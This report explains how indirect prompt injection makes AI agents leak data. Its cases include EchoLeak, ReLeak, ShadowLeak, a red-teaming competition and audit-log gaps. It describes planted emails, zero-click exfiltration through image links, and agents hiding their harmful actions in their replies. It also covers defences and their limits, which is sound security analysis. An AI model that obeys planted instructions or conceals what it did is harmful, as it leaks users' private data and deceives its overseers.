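A leak is much harder to recognise when a company produces something that resembles what a customer typed than when a search engine shows the leaked text itself. A dispute over such a resemblance followed Anthropic's announcement in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted to edit genes. The agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. In early October the new system's function was still unknown.

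Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to *The New York Times*'s *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, Anthropic had said in September that Claude was not trained on user transcripts and that the company's biology team cannot access them.

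If both of Anthropic's statements are correct, they rule out the two most obvious routes, through the model's weights and through an employee who read the chats. They also go further than Anthropic's published consumer terms, which have allowed training on chats with the user's permission since 2025. Independent discovery is a serious possibility either way, because both groups were looking for the same sort of thing, and people searching the same DNA databases can find the same enzymes without being in contact.

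Each of these explanations predicts similar results, so the similarity cannot show which is correct. A canary, such as an invented sequence in the shared notes, would have helped if it had later appeared in Anthropic's results, but scientists do not normally plant false data in their own work. Anthropic holds the other useful evidence: the list of the model's training data, the record of who opened the team's conversations, and the instructions that people gave to the 950 agents. The Copenhagen researchers can compare only the two results and the dates, but an independent examiner with access to all of Anthropic's evidence could probably determine which explanation is correct.

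## How can text that an agent reads make it give data away?

An agent can give data to an outsider even when its user, its owner and the model's provider have all followed the rules. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads, which doesn't require a password or an account at the victim's company. If the agent reads incoming email, the attacker may need only an employee's address.

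### One stream of tokens

An agent's model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which may include both the user's request and the text of a stranger's email. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to prioritize the user's words over the contents of a document. But a model learns this priority from examples, and nothing outside the model enforces it. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions planted in a document, but the model may still follow one.

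Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that checks of this kind are unreliable for language models because ordinary language has no fixed format that a program could check. For example, a request for the March figures is an instruction when the user types it, but only information when it appears in an email that the user wants summarised.

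A model that ignored every instruction in a document would also be much less useful. People ask agents to handle the requests in an inbox or apply an editor's comments to a draft, so the model has to work out from context which of other people's instructions the user would endorse. A human assistant has the same problem, but usually knows things that never get into a prompt, such as whether the firm has ever dealt with the sender.

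Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave the first full account of attacks through text that a model retrieves. They showed that a stranger can use such text to affect other people's sessions remotely, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. They compared processing retrieved text to running an unknown program. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications they had built with GPT-4. The harms they described included data theft, fraud and disinformation. They foresaw an email assistant that reads a planted message, looks up personal data and emails it out. They also noted that an attacker may only have to state a goal, because the model can work out the steps. Better planning could therefore make agents easier to misuse, although developers also train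 newer models to resist planted instructions.

### Three conditions for a leak

According to Willison, an agent can leak data when it meets three conditions: it has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may control, and it can communicate externally.

Suppose an architecture firm's office manager has an agent that can read the firm's email and shared files and send messages. A stranger emails the firm something that looks like a supplier's brochure but contains instructions for the agent. A few days later, the manager asks the agent to compare this month's offers from suppliers. The agent reads the brochure along with the real offers, follows the instructions, opens the firm's unfinished bid for a school building and sends the price to the stranger. It also gives the manager the comparison, which may be a good one, so the manager may not notice the leak.

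The firm can stop this leak by removing any one of the conditions.

| Condition removed | Why the bid stays inside | What the firm loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to private data | The agent cannot open the bid | It cannot check an offer against the budget or last year's prices |
| Untrusted content | The agent never reads the brochure | It cannot handle mail from outside or do research on the web |
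| Outward communication | The agent can show the bid only to the manager | It cannot answer suppliers, book anything or look at live web pages |

The conditions are hard to separate in practice. A mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so a single email tool meets the first two conditions. If the firm blocked the agent from its shared files but still let it read the mailbox, the stranger could no longer get the bid but might still get a rival supplier's prices. Cutting off untrusted content is also difficult, because staff paste outside text into internal documents.

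An agent can communicate outward without sending a message. If it loads an image from a web address that contains a price, the owner of that address can read the price in the server's log. An agent can also write the data somewhere an outsider can read it later. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official connector, a tool that let agents work with the code-sharing site. An agent using it could open private projects, publish proposed changes and read problem reports that anybody could file, so one tool met all three conditions.

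Willison lists 17 cases of this kind between April 2023 and June 2025, in products from Google, Amazon, Slack, Anthropic and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the path through which the data left. That is understandable, since closing one path barely affects users, while an assistant that can't read email or files loses most of its usefulness. But the agent still follows planted instructions, and someone may find another path. Vendors also can't protect people who combine tools themselves. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, makes it easy to combine one maker's mail reader with another's file browser, and both makers may be unaware that the combination meets all three conditions.

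### EchoLeak and the boundary that failed

The best-documented case involves Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Copilot can read the emails, chats and files that its user can open, including emails from strangers. Microsoft tried to stop Copilot from sending data out by restricting what its answers could load or link to. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that these restrictions could fail and named the flaw EchoLeak.

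According to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack took effect when the targeted employee asked Copilot about a subject mentioned in an email the attacker had sent earlier, because Copilot then retrieved that email as relevant material. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. The employee still had to use Copilot, but only in the way Microsoft intended.

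In one sense Microsoft's access controls worked, because Copilot opened only material that the employee was entitled to see. But the controls did not restrict whose instructions Copilot followed while it had that material. Someone without an account could therefore direct an assistant that could read whatever the employee could. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said the basic design flaw is that agents use trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process" (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

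Microsoft had several other protections. A classifier, a program that sorts text into safe and suspect, checked for planted instructions. Other software removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule limited which addresses the page could contact. All of them failed against the same email. Several layers of defence help less than one might expect if the attacker can study each layer in advance, and Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot was built.

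Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Gruss told Goldman that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full repair to May. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June 2025. The public record, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Gruss considered five months a very long time for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to the problem being new to Microsoft's teams.

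Microsoft told Goldman that it had dealt with the flaw before any customer was affected, and its advisory reported no exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. This may well be right, since Aim kept the flaw secret until it was fixed. But Microsoft did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked.

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began removing certain links and images from outside messages before Copilot reads them, and added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's prompts in some situations. The first change blocks specific routes by which data can leave. The second is more thorough, because text that never reaches the model cannot influence it, but a firm that uses this option can no longer have Copilot summarize its customers' email.

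Sources disagree about how new EchoLeak was. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which a prompt injection caused concrete data theft from an AI system in public use. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison seems more accurate about the mechanism, and "data theft" is too strong for a demonstration without a known victim. But it does matter that the attack required no click, because employers train staff not to click on suspicious links, and that training would not have helped here.

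### The same pattern in 2026

Microsoft has had to repair Copilot several more times. In June, Underhill (2026) reported in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* on a flaw that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. In August, the security company Varonis disclosed another set of flaws, which Microsoft patched on its servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

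The closest parallel to EchoLeak is a set of three more zero-click leaks in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026) disclosed them in *ReLeak*, a Cato AI Labs report, on 3 December 2026, almost eighteen months after Microsoft's first advisory. An unread email could again cause the leak once the user made an ordinary request that led Copilot to retrieve the email, as AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains. Data could leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outward traffic from the sandbox, the closed-off environment where such code runs, but the block failed. Microsoft repaired the three leaks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. Cato knows of no real attack that used them.

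The EchoLeak repairs could have worked perfectly and still not have prevented ReLeak, because each repair blocks only one way of sending data out, and Copilot has gained many features since 2023 that can contact another computer. Whoever adds a feature that loads a file or runs a program has to check whether planted text could cause it to send data out. Microsoft evidently overlooked this risk in at least three features.

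Atlassian, which makes software for planning projects and sharing internal documents, has had similar problems with its assistant, Rovo. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, reports that Atlassian fixed a flaw that let one crafted link make Rovo send out company data. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a leak that needed no click and got past an organisation's own controls on web search. Administrators who had restricted web search could reasonably have thought that Rovo no longer had a way to contact outsiders.

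xAI was slower to respond. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that xAI's chatbot Grok could still leak users' chats after reading a hostile web page, although the company had known of the problem since June.

These disclosures show that the weakness is not limited to one model or one company's programming, but they are not a basis for ranking vendors. Copilot appears most often, but it is widely used in offices and researchers have a lot to gain from examining it. A product with no published flaws may be safe or may not have been examined. Researchers caused these leaks to prove that they were possible, so the cases don't show whether criminals use the same methods.

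### Detecting planted instructions

Vendors try to recognise planted instructions before an agent acts on them. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google does this for the Gemini assistant in Gmail, Docs and its other office programs. Staff and outside researchers look for new attacks, software generates variants of them, and Google uses the results to retrain its classifiers and to train Gemini itself to ignore instructions in documents. Google then runs simulated attacks with and without each defence. Gavish presents this as ongoing work, calling indirect prompt injection "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." He reports that the training has lowered the attacks' success rate without making Gemini less efficient, but gives no figures, so customers cannot judge how much risk remains.

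Sellers of separate filtering products are often more confident, but Willison is deeply suspicious of their claims to catch "95% of attacks" and considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If a filter misses each attempt independently with a probability of 5%, the chance that at least one gets through is 64% after 20 attempts and more than 99% after 100. An attacker can send 100 emails at almost no cost. This calculation may even understate the risk, because an attacker with a copy of the product can test messages privately and send only one that works. A 95% filter is still useful against careless attackers, but it isn't a good enough reason to give an agent access to the payroll.

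A stricter filter would miss fewer attacks but would also block more legitimate mail. Business email is full of instructions, many of them urgent and some from people the recipient has never met, so legitimate messages can resemble attacks. Microsoft's classifier failed against EchoLeak because the attack email was worded like an ordinary message to its human recipient.

### Restricting links, images and actions

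Fixed rules avoid some of this guesswork. A program can delete every outside link from an agent's answer without deciding whether the link is malicious. Google's rules also limit which tools an agent may use in sequence. At the architecture firm, such a rule could forbid the agent from sending a message after it has opened both a stranger's email and a confidential file. Gavish notes that Google can change these rules faster than it can retrain a model, which helps when a new attack appears.

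Such a rule is dependable only for the paths it covers. EchoLeak got past restrictions on links, images and web addresses, and ReLeak found more ways to get data out after Microsoft had tightened those restrictions. Strict rules also block legitimate work. The office manager may want the agent to check the budget and then answer a supplier, but the firm would have to forbid that sequence.

### Asking the user first

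Many agents ask for confirmation before they send a message or change a file. If the agent shows the full message and its recipient, the manager has a good chance of spotting an unfamiliar address. Confirmation works less well for actions that don't seem to users to send anything, such as loading a picture. Users also get tired of being asked and may tell the agent to stop asking. One approval then covers later actions that the user never sees, as happened with the saved commands in Claude Code.

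The confirmation step can also fail. The security company Manifold Security found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, did not check that the click starting one of its nine built-in tasks came from the user. Another extension in the same browser could therefore make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). This was an ordinary programming error rather than an indirect prompt injection, because the attack needed no planted text. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity, and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happened silently.

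None of the vendors' accounts gives a failure rate for user confirmation. Measuring one would be harder than testing a classifier, because it would require real users doing real work and getting enough confirmation requests to become bored. If participants knew they were looking for an attack, the test would probably overstate how well confirmation works.

### Cutting the outward connection

A more drastic defence is to let the agent keep its private data and reading material but remove most of its ways to contact anyone. OpenAI did this with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that it began offering to personal accounts in June 2026. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what users give up. Agent mode and deep research, which does longer investigations on the web, stop working. ChatGPT can no longer download files for analysis and may not show images in ordinary answers. It can browse only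 stored copies of web pages, because reading a stored copy sends no request to the page's owner. These copies may be out of date.

Willison (2026) welcomed the setting, which removes most of the third condition but leaves the second in place. OpenAI acknowledges that instructions planted in an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. The office manager could then get a comparison that unfairly favours the stranger's offer, though the bid would stay inside the firm.

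Lockdown Mode also has gaps that a user might not expect. It does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically switch off connected apps, so administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result. For example, a comment on a shared document might be visible to an attacker if a supplier can read the document. A user can also turn the setting off for a single chat, perhaps to finish work that needs a blocked feature.

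OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot get out. In September 2026, it patched a flaw that let data leave ChatGPT despite Lockdown Mode, and the security company Check Point disclosed the flaw in November, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

### Keeping instructions and data apart

Gruss, like Reddy and Gujral, would prefer to deal with the cause by separating trusted instructions from untrusted text. Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling all outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions within it. This takes little effort, but it works only if the model does as it is told, and planted instructions already defeat that kind of learned behaviour. They also suggest that Copilot should never put outside email into the same prompt as a user's internal documents, which would be a much firmer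 boundary because software can enforce it.

Willison points to research on agent designs with a similar aim. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger any action with consequences. For instance, the architecture firm's agent could plan its steps from the manager's request before opening any email. It might plan to read the offers, fill in a table and show it to the manager. Ordinary software would then block any step outside the plan, so an instruction in the brochure to open the bid would have no effect. The brochure's text could still cause the agent to enter a false price in the table. The agent would also be less flexible, since it could not follow a supplier's legitimate reference to a price list stored elsewhere.

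These designs are for people who build agents. Someone who connects ready-made tools usually can't add such a boundary, and Willison advises them to avoid combining the three conditions. The office manager could use one agent for suppliers' email, without access to files or the web, and a second for the firm's own documents. The manager would then have to copy the results from one to the other by hand. Typing in the prices would be fairly safe, but pasting the first agent's whole summary into the second could include the planted instructions.

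## Would the user or the employer see an agent leak data?

The architecture firm's office manager, whose agent sent the price of a bid to a stranger, would see only the comparison of suppliers' offers unless the agent mentioned the leak or the manager went looking for it.

### The reply and the record behind it

The model writes the agent's final reply, and nothing forces it to list everything the agent did. Planted instructions can also tell it to leave something out. The record of tool calls is more reliable because ordinary software keeps it. Each time the agent uses a tool, that software can store the tool's name, the details the model supplied (such as a file name or a recipient's address) and the result. At the architecture firm, the entries for opening the bid and sending the message to the stranger would reveal the leak.

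Those entries would be easy to miss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the manager gives the agent 20 tasks a day and each takes 60 tool calls. That makes 1,200 entries a day, some with a whole email or document attached. Reading them would take longer than comparing the offers by hand. The two entries would also look normal, since the agent routinely opens the firm's files and writes to suppliers. To spot the leak, the manager would have to realise that this task did not require the bid.

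Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, argue that these records are too long and complex for people to check in practice. They think the same of the model's written reasoning, which providers often don't show in full. They didn't test this on users, but few people would give an agent a job and then read every step.

### A competition in hidden attacks

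The paper's main evidence comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI. The British AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, took part in the project. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by planting instructions in material that agents would read. They made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

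The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent had tools for work such as shopping, health care or finance; in 15, it wrote code; and in 8, it operated a computer through screenshots and mouse clicks. Each scenario had an innocent request from a user, a place for the attacker's text, and a harmful action that the attacker had to make the agent take. In one, the user asks an email assistant whether anything is urgent. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

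In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply hid it. A program checked the action, for example by comparing the agent's tool calls with the one the attacker wanted. A language model then scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 for each. The response always had to show no sign of the planted instruction or the harmful action, and in some scenarios it also had to give the user a false explanation for what the agent had done.

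Seven scenarios used only the program to judge success, so an attack could succeed even if the agent told the user everything. Two used only the score for the response. Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that an attack counted only if the agent both did the harm and hid it, which is true of most scenarios but not all. The 8,648 successes may therefore include some that a user could have seen.

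They also include attacks that caused other harm, such as a missed deadline, but disclosed nothing. Dziemian and colleagues do not break down the scenarios or the successes by type of harm, so readers cannot calculate what share involved data theft.

Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). Newer models have replaced both. These rates exclude four scenarios from a pilot round. In the other 37, attackers succeeded at least once against Gemini in every scenario and against Opus in 13. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that the differences between models did not simply follow their general ability. The rates count every attempt, including about 204,000 that participants never submitted for judging. This probably matters little, because participants competing for a prize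 had good reason to submit any attack that seemed to work.

A more useful measure of what a user would see is how often the response concealed the harmful action once the agent had taken it. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its response passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases. Opus took the action far less often, and its response passed in about 24% of those cases. The attackers were trying to hide the action from the user, but they often failed to do so even when the agent took it.

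This is less reassuring than it sounds. A response could fail because it lacked a convincing excuse or contained a faint hint that something was wrong, and a busy reader might miss the hint. The reply also comes after the action, so even if the agent honestly reports that it has sent the bid to a new address, the manager learns of the leak too late to undo it.

### What a rate of 0.5% means

The 0.5% figure is the share of attacks that worked, so the risk depends on how many attacks an agent receives. Dziemian warns that even this rate is a serious weakness because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But most of those inputs are not attacks, and an agent that reads 5,000 harmless emails will not leak anything through this route.

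If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39% after 100 attempts, 92% after 500 and more than 99% after 1,000.

The attempts in the competition were clearly not independent. Opus faced about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If each had had the same independent chance of success, and participants had spread them evenly, about 7 of the 37 scenarios should have had no successful attack, but 24 had none. Some of the gap may come from participants concentrating on certain scenarios, but it also suggests that some tasks are much safer than the average and others much more dangerous. A firm can't tell from the overall 0.5% success rate which kind of task it has given its agent.

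The rates don't show how often attacks succeed in real life either. Competitors could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text would appear. They knew which action they had to cause and could see which tools the agent had already used. A stranger who writes to the architecture firm would know almost none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound, though only for attacks that must work in a single turn. An attacker who could build up to the request over several turns might succeed more often.

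Some other conditions favoured the attackers. The organisers asked providers to turn off extra filters, and most models ran without step-by-step reasoning, though reasoning seemed to help the one model tested both ways resist attacks. The researchers judged each attack only once, and some successful attacks failed when the researchers reran them.

Attackers who know less seem to do much worse. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an assistant and make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, whereas a 0.5% success rate would have produced about 30 leaks. The assistant used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions expressly prohibited revealing secrets in response to an email, so the attackers' lack of knowledge may be only part of the reason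 they failed.

The challenge also attracted attention that a quiet thief would want to avoid. So many emails arrived that Google suspended the account. An attacker can prevent this by practising elsewhere first, perhaps even on a different model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the other models.

### Newer models

Gray Swan has held further competitions and uses attacks from them as a standard test. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from July. Anthropic's September system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a later version of the test.

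| Model | Version of the test | Success in one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Most of the rival models in the September test had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts, though the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%. The comparison is not exact, because Gray Swan ran Claude with its standard blocking filters but without its special protection against planted instructions, while other companies' public services may have had such protection.

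Opus 5's figure for 15 attempts more than doubled in two months. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report, and an older Claude model now answered some requests instead of the one being tested. A low score depends partly on the attacks in the test, so it can go out of date even if the model stays the same. The table gives another reason to doubt that attempts are independent. If each attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported figure.

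Fable 5.1 did much worse against an attacker that had trained on the test scenarios. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker, which learns from its failures, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. In the same scenarios against Fable 5.1, with 200 attempts at each, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. When Anthropic switched on its detector for planted instructions, those figures fell to 2.05% and 18 scenarios. Real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task they will attack, but the gap between 0.1% and 9.26% shows how much testing with a fixed list of attacks can understate a model's vulnerability.

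Other published results are harder to compare. Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the model ran in the company's own software, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections in its evaluation, according to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, just as the AI companies have an interest in low attack success rates. Anthropic has released a newer model since the September report, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

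These newer rates don't separate hidden attacks from visible ones, which is their main limitation for users. Anthropic counts how often a model follows a planted instruction, whether or not the reply reveals the attack. The older competition is still the better guide to how often replies hide it.

Providers are automating some of the monitoring. Claude Code's default mode now checks incoming tool results for planted instructions and uses a separate classifier to block tool calls that look dangerous. These checks can miss an attack, but they run before the data leaves and don't depend on anyone reading the record.

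### Traffic that never crosses the company's network

An employer can look for leaks in places the user never sees. Many companies send their staff's web traffic through a gateway that records which sites each computer contacts, and some also run monitoring software on the computers themselves. In EchoLeak, the data left when the employee's browser displayed Copilot's answer, so the employer could at least have recorded the traffic.

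An employer monitoring its own network would not have seen data leak through ShadowLeak, a flaw that the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025. Radware's *ShadowLeak* concerns Deep Research, the ChatGPT feature for long investigations, when a user has connected it to a Gmail account. The agent runs on OpenAI's servers, where it fetches messages from Google and opens web pages. The employee's laptop only sends the question to ChatGPT and receives the report.

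Radware showed that one planted email could make the agent take personal details from the mailbox and send them to an outside server. The data travelled from OpenAI's servers to the attacker's without passing through the employer's gateway or the employee's browser. In its announcement, Radware (2025) said there were no visible signs on the network or the device. Radware sells protection for agents, but this part of its argument doesn't depend on its own tests, because a company cannot inspect traffic that never reaches its equipment.

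The employer might still have had some traces. The planted email might still be in the mailbox, though its instructions could be invisible to a human reader. Google could in principle record that ChatGPT had opened certain messages, but the employee had authorized this access, and an ordinary Deep Research task would leave the same record. The most useful evidence was at OpenAI, whose servers made the request to the attacker's address, so an employer investigating the leak would have depended on what OpenAI had logged and was willing to share.

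OpenAI was also in the best position to stop the leak. Radware found that ChatGPT limited the addresses from which it would load images on a user's screen, but found no such limit on the pages Deep Research could open. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. Radware says OpenAI repaired it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Ynetnews' *Israeli firm uncovers ChatGPT vulnerability that leaks data without a click* gives the same date for OpenAI's confirmation, and SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Targeted in Server-Side Data Theft Attack* also reports the repair.

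Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them, and continuously checking that the agent's actions still match what its user asked for. An employer may be able to remove hidden text in its own mail system, but it would probably need the provider's help to check the actions of an agent that runs on somebody else's servers.

### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

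When a provider runs the agent, the customer's main evidence is often a log that the provider supplies. Microsoft gives organisations an audit log of who opened which documents in its cloud, and the log is supposed to include documents that Copilot opened for a user. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any record in the log that it had opened the file. Korman found this while trying to create log entries for a product test, and describes it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

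A dishonest employee could have exploited the gap, but it could also occur by accident. Korman concluded that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 might have an incomplete log. His stronger claim, that a Copilot customer's log is "probably wrong", is an informed guess, because there is no public count of the missing entries.

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on 17 August and rated it "important", as Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* also reports. It did not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track flaws. Microsoft first told Korman that it issues CVEs only when customers must act to protect themselves, and this fix reached them automatically. It later said the flaw's rating was too low for a CVE. On 14 August it told Korman that it had no plans to inform customers.

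Microsoft's reasoning makes some sense for software that customers no longer need to fix, but it works poorly for a log. Customers may rely on old entries for years, and fixing the software does not by itself add the missing ones. A hospital that checks in 2026 whether anyone opened a patient's file the previous spring may find no record and conclude that nobody did. If it knew about the gap, it could look for other evidence, such as the chats themselves.

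Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the gap a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft had known for months. The gap therefore probably existed in early 2025, when attackers could still have used EchoLeak against Copilot's customers. If a customer searched the audit log after Microsoft announced EchoLeak that June and found nothing suspicious, that would not have proved that Copilot had opened nothing it shouldn't have.

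When Copilot opens a file for someone, the log is meant to record an interaction with Copilot instead of the usual entry for a user opening a file. Korman thinks this is right, because the user did not open the file directly. But even if the log is complete, an investigator who searches only for the usual entries will miss everything Copilot read.

A second logging gap appeared soon afterwards in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for organisations to build their own agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025 the product did not log certain changes that administrators made to agents. These included changes to who could use an agent, how users had to identify themselves and whether logging was on. Without those entries, an employer might be unable to find out who had opened an agent to a wider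 group, or when. Datadog reported the problem on 2 September, and Microsoft fixed it by 5 October. But two of the four types of log entry later became unreliable again and were still unreliable in March 2026.

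## Are attackers stealing data this way outside research?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of criminals stealing customers' data through indirect prompt injection. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the similar leaks in other products were researchers' demonstrations. However, people do plant instructions for agents on real websites, and criminals sell tools for doing so.

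### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*, which describes a search for instructions planted in web pages. The search used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion pages a month. Software first looked for well-known phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified each match as aimed at AI systems or part of the page's normal text, and people checked the results. Most of the early matches were false alarms, because security researchers quote examples of prompt injection when they write about it.

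Many of the real instructions were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A few were crude attempts to steal data. Google's example of such an attempt was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 web pages. The researchers searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, or 1.2 billion web addresses, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, and rejected more than half of the matches after a partly manual check. About eight pages in a million from that archive contained a planted instruction. The totals also include pages found through Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected computers.

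| Apparent aim | Instances | Sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, a source or a job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data from the AI | 13 | 10 |

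Some instances had more than one aim. Of the 13 attempts to obtain data, nine were aimed at the AI's standing instructions and only four at other secrets. In the Common Crawl part of the sample, site owners had written roughly four-fifths of the embedded instructions. Only 220 came from users' comments and posts, which are probably the easiest way for an outsider to plant text on a site.

Google repeated its scan on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the underlying numbers, and its malicious category also includes attempts to delete files on a user's computer. A few sites could also be enough to produce it, since Khodayari and colleagues found one wording on 548 pages of a single site.

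They also tested whether models obey this kind of text by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each in four formats. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text, which removes the formatting that shows a passage was hidden from human readers. The two commercial models followed the instruction in 5 of 800 trials. These figures are weak evidence about data theft, because the models only wrote summaries and could not send anything out. The 100 pages also probably included very few of the 13 attempts to obtain data.

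### What a search of the web misses

An attacker who wants a particular company's data has better places to plant instructions than a public web page. The attacker would have to wait for an agent with access to something valuable to visit the page, but can send an email straight to a chosen employee, whose agent can probably read the rest of the mailbox. EchoLeak used an email for this reason. Neither search covered email, calendars or private documents. Common Crawl also lacks most social media because it skips pages that require a login, and Google is leaving social media to a separate study.

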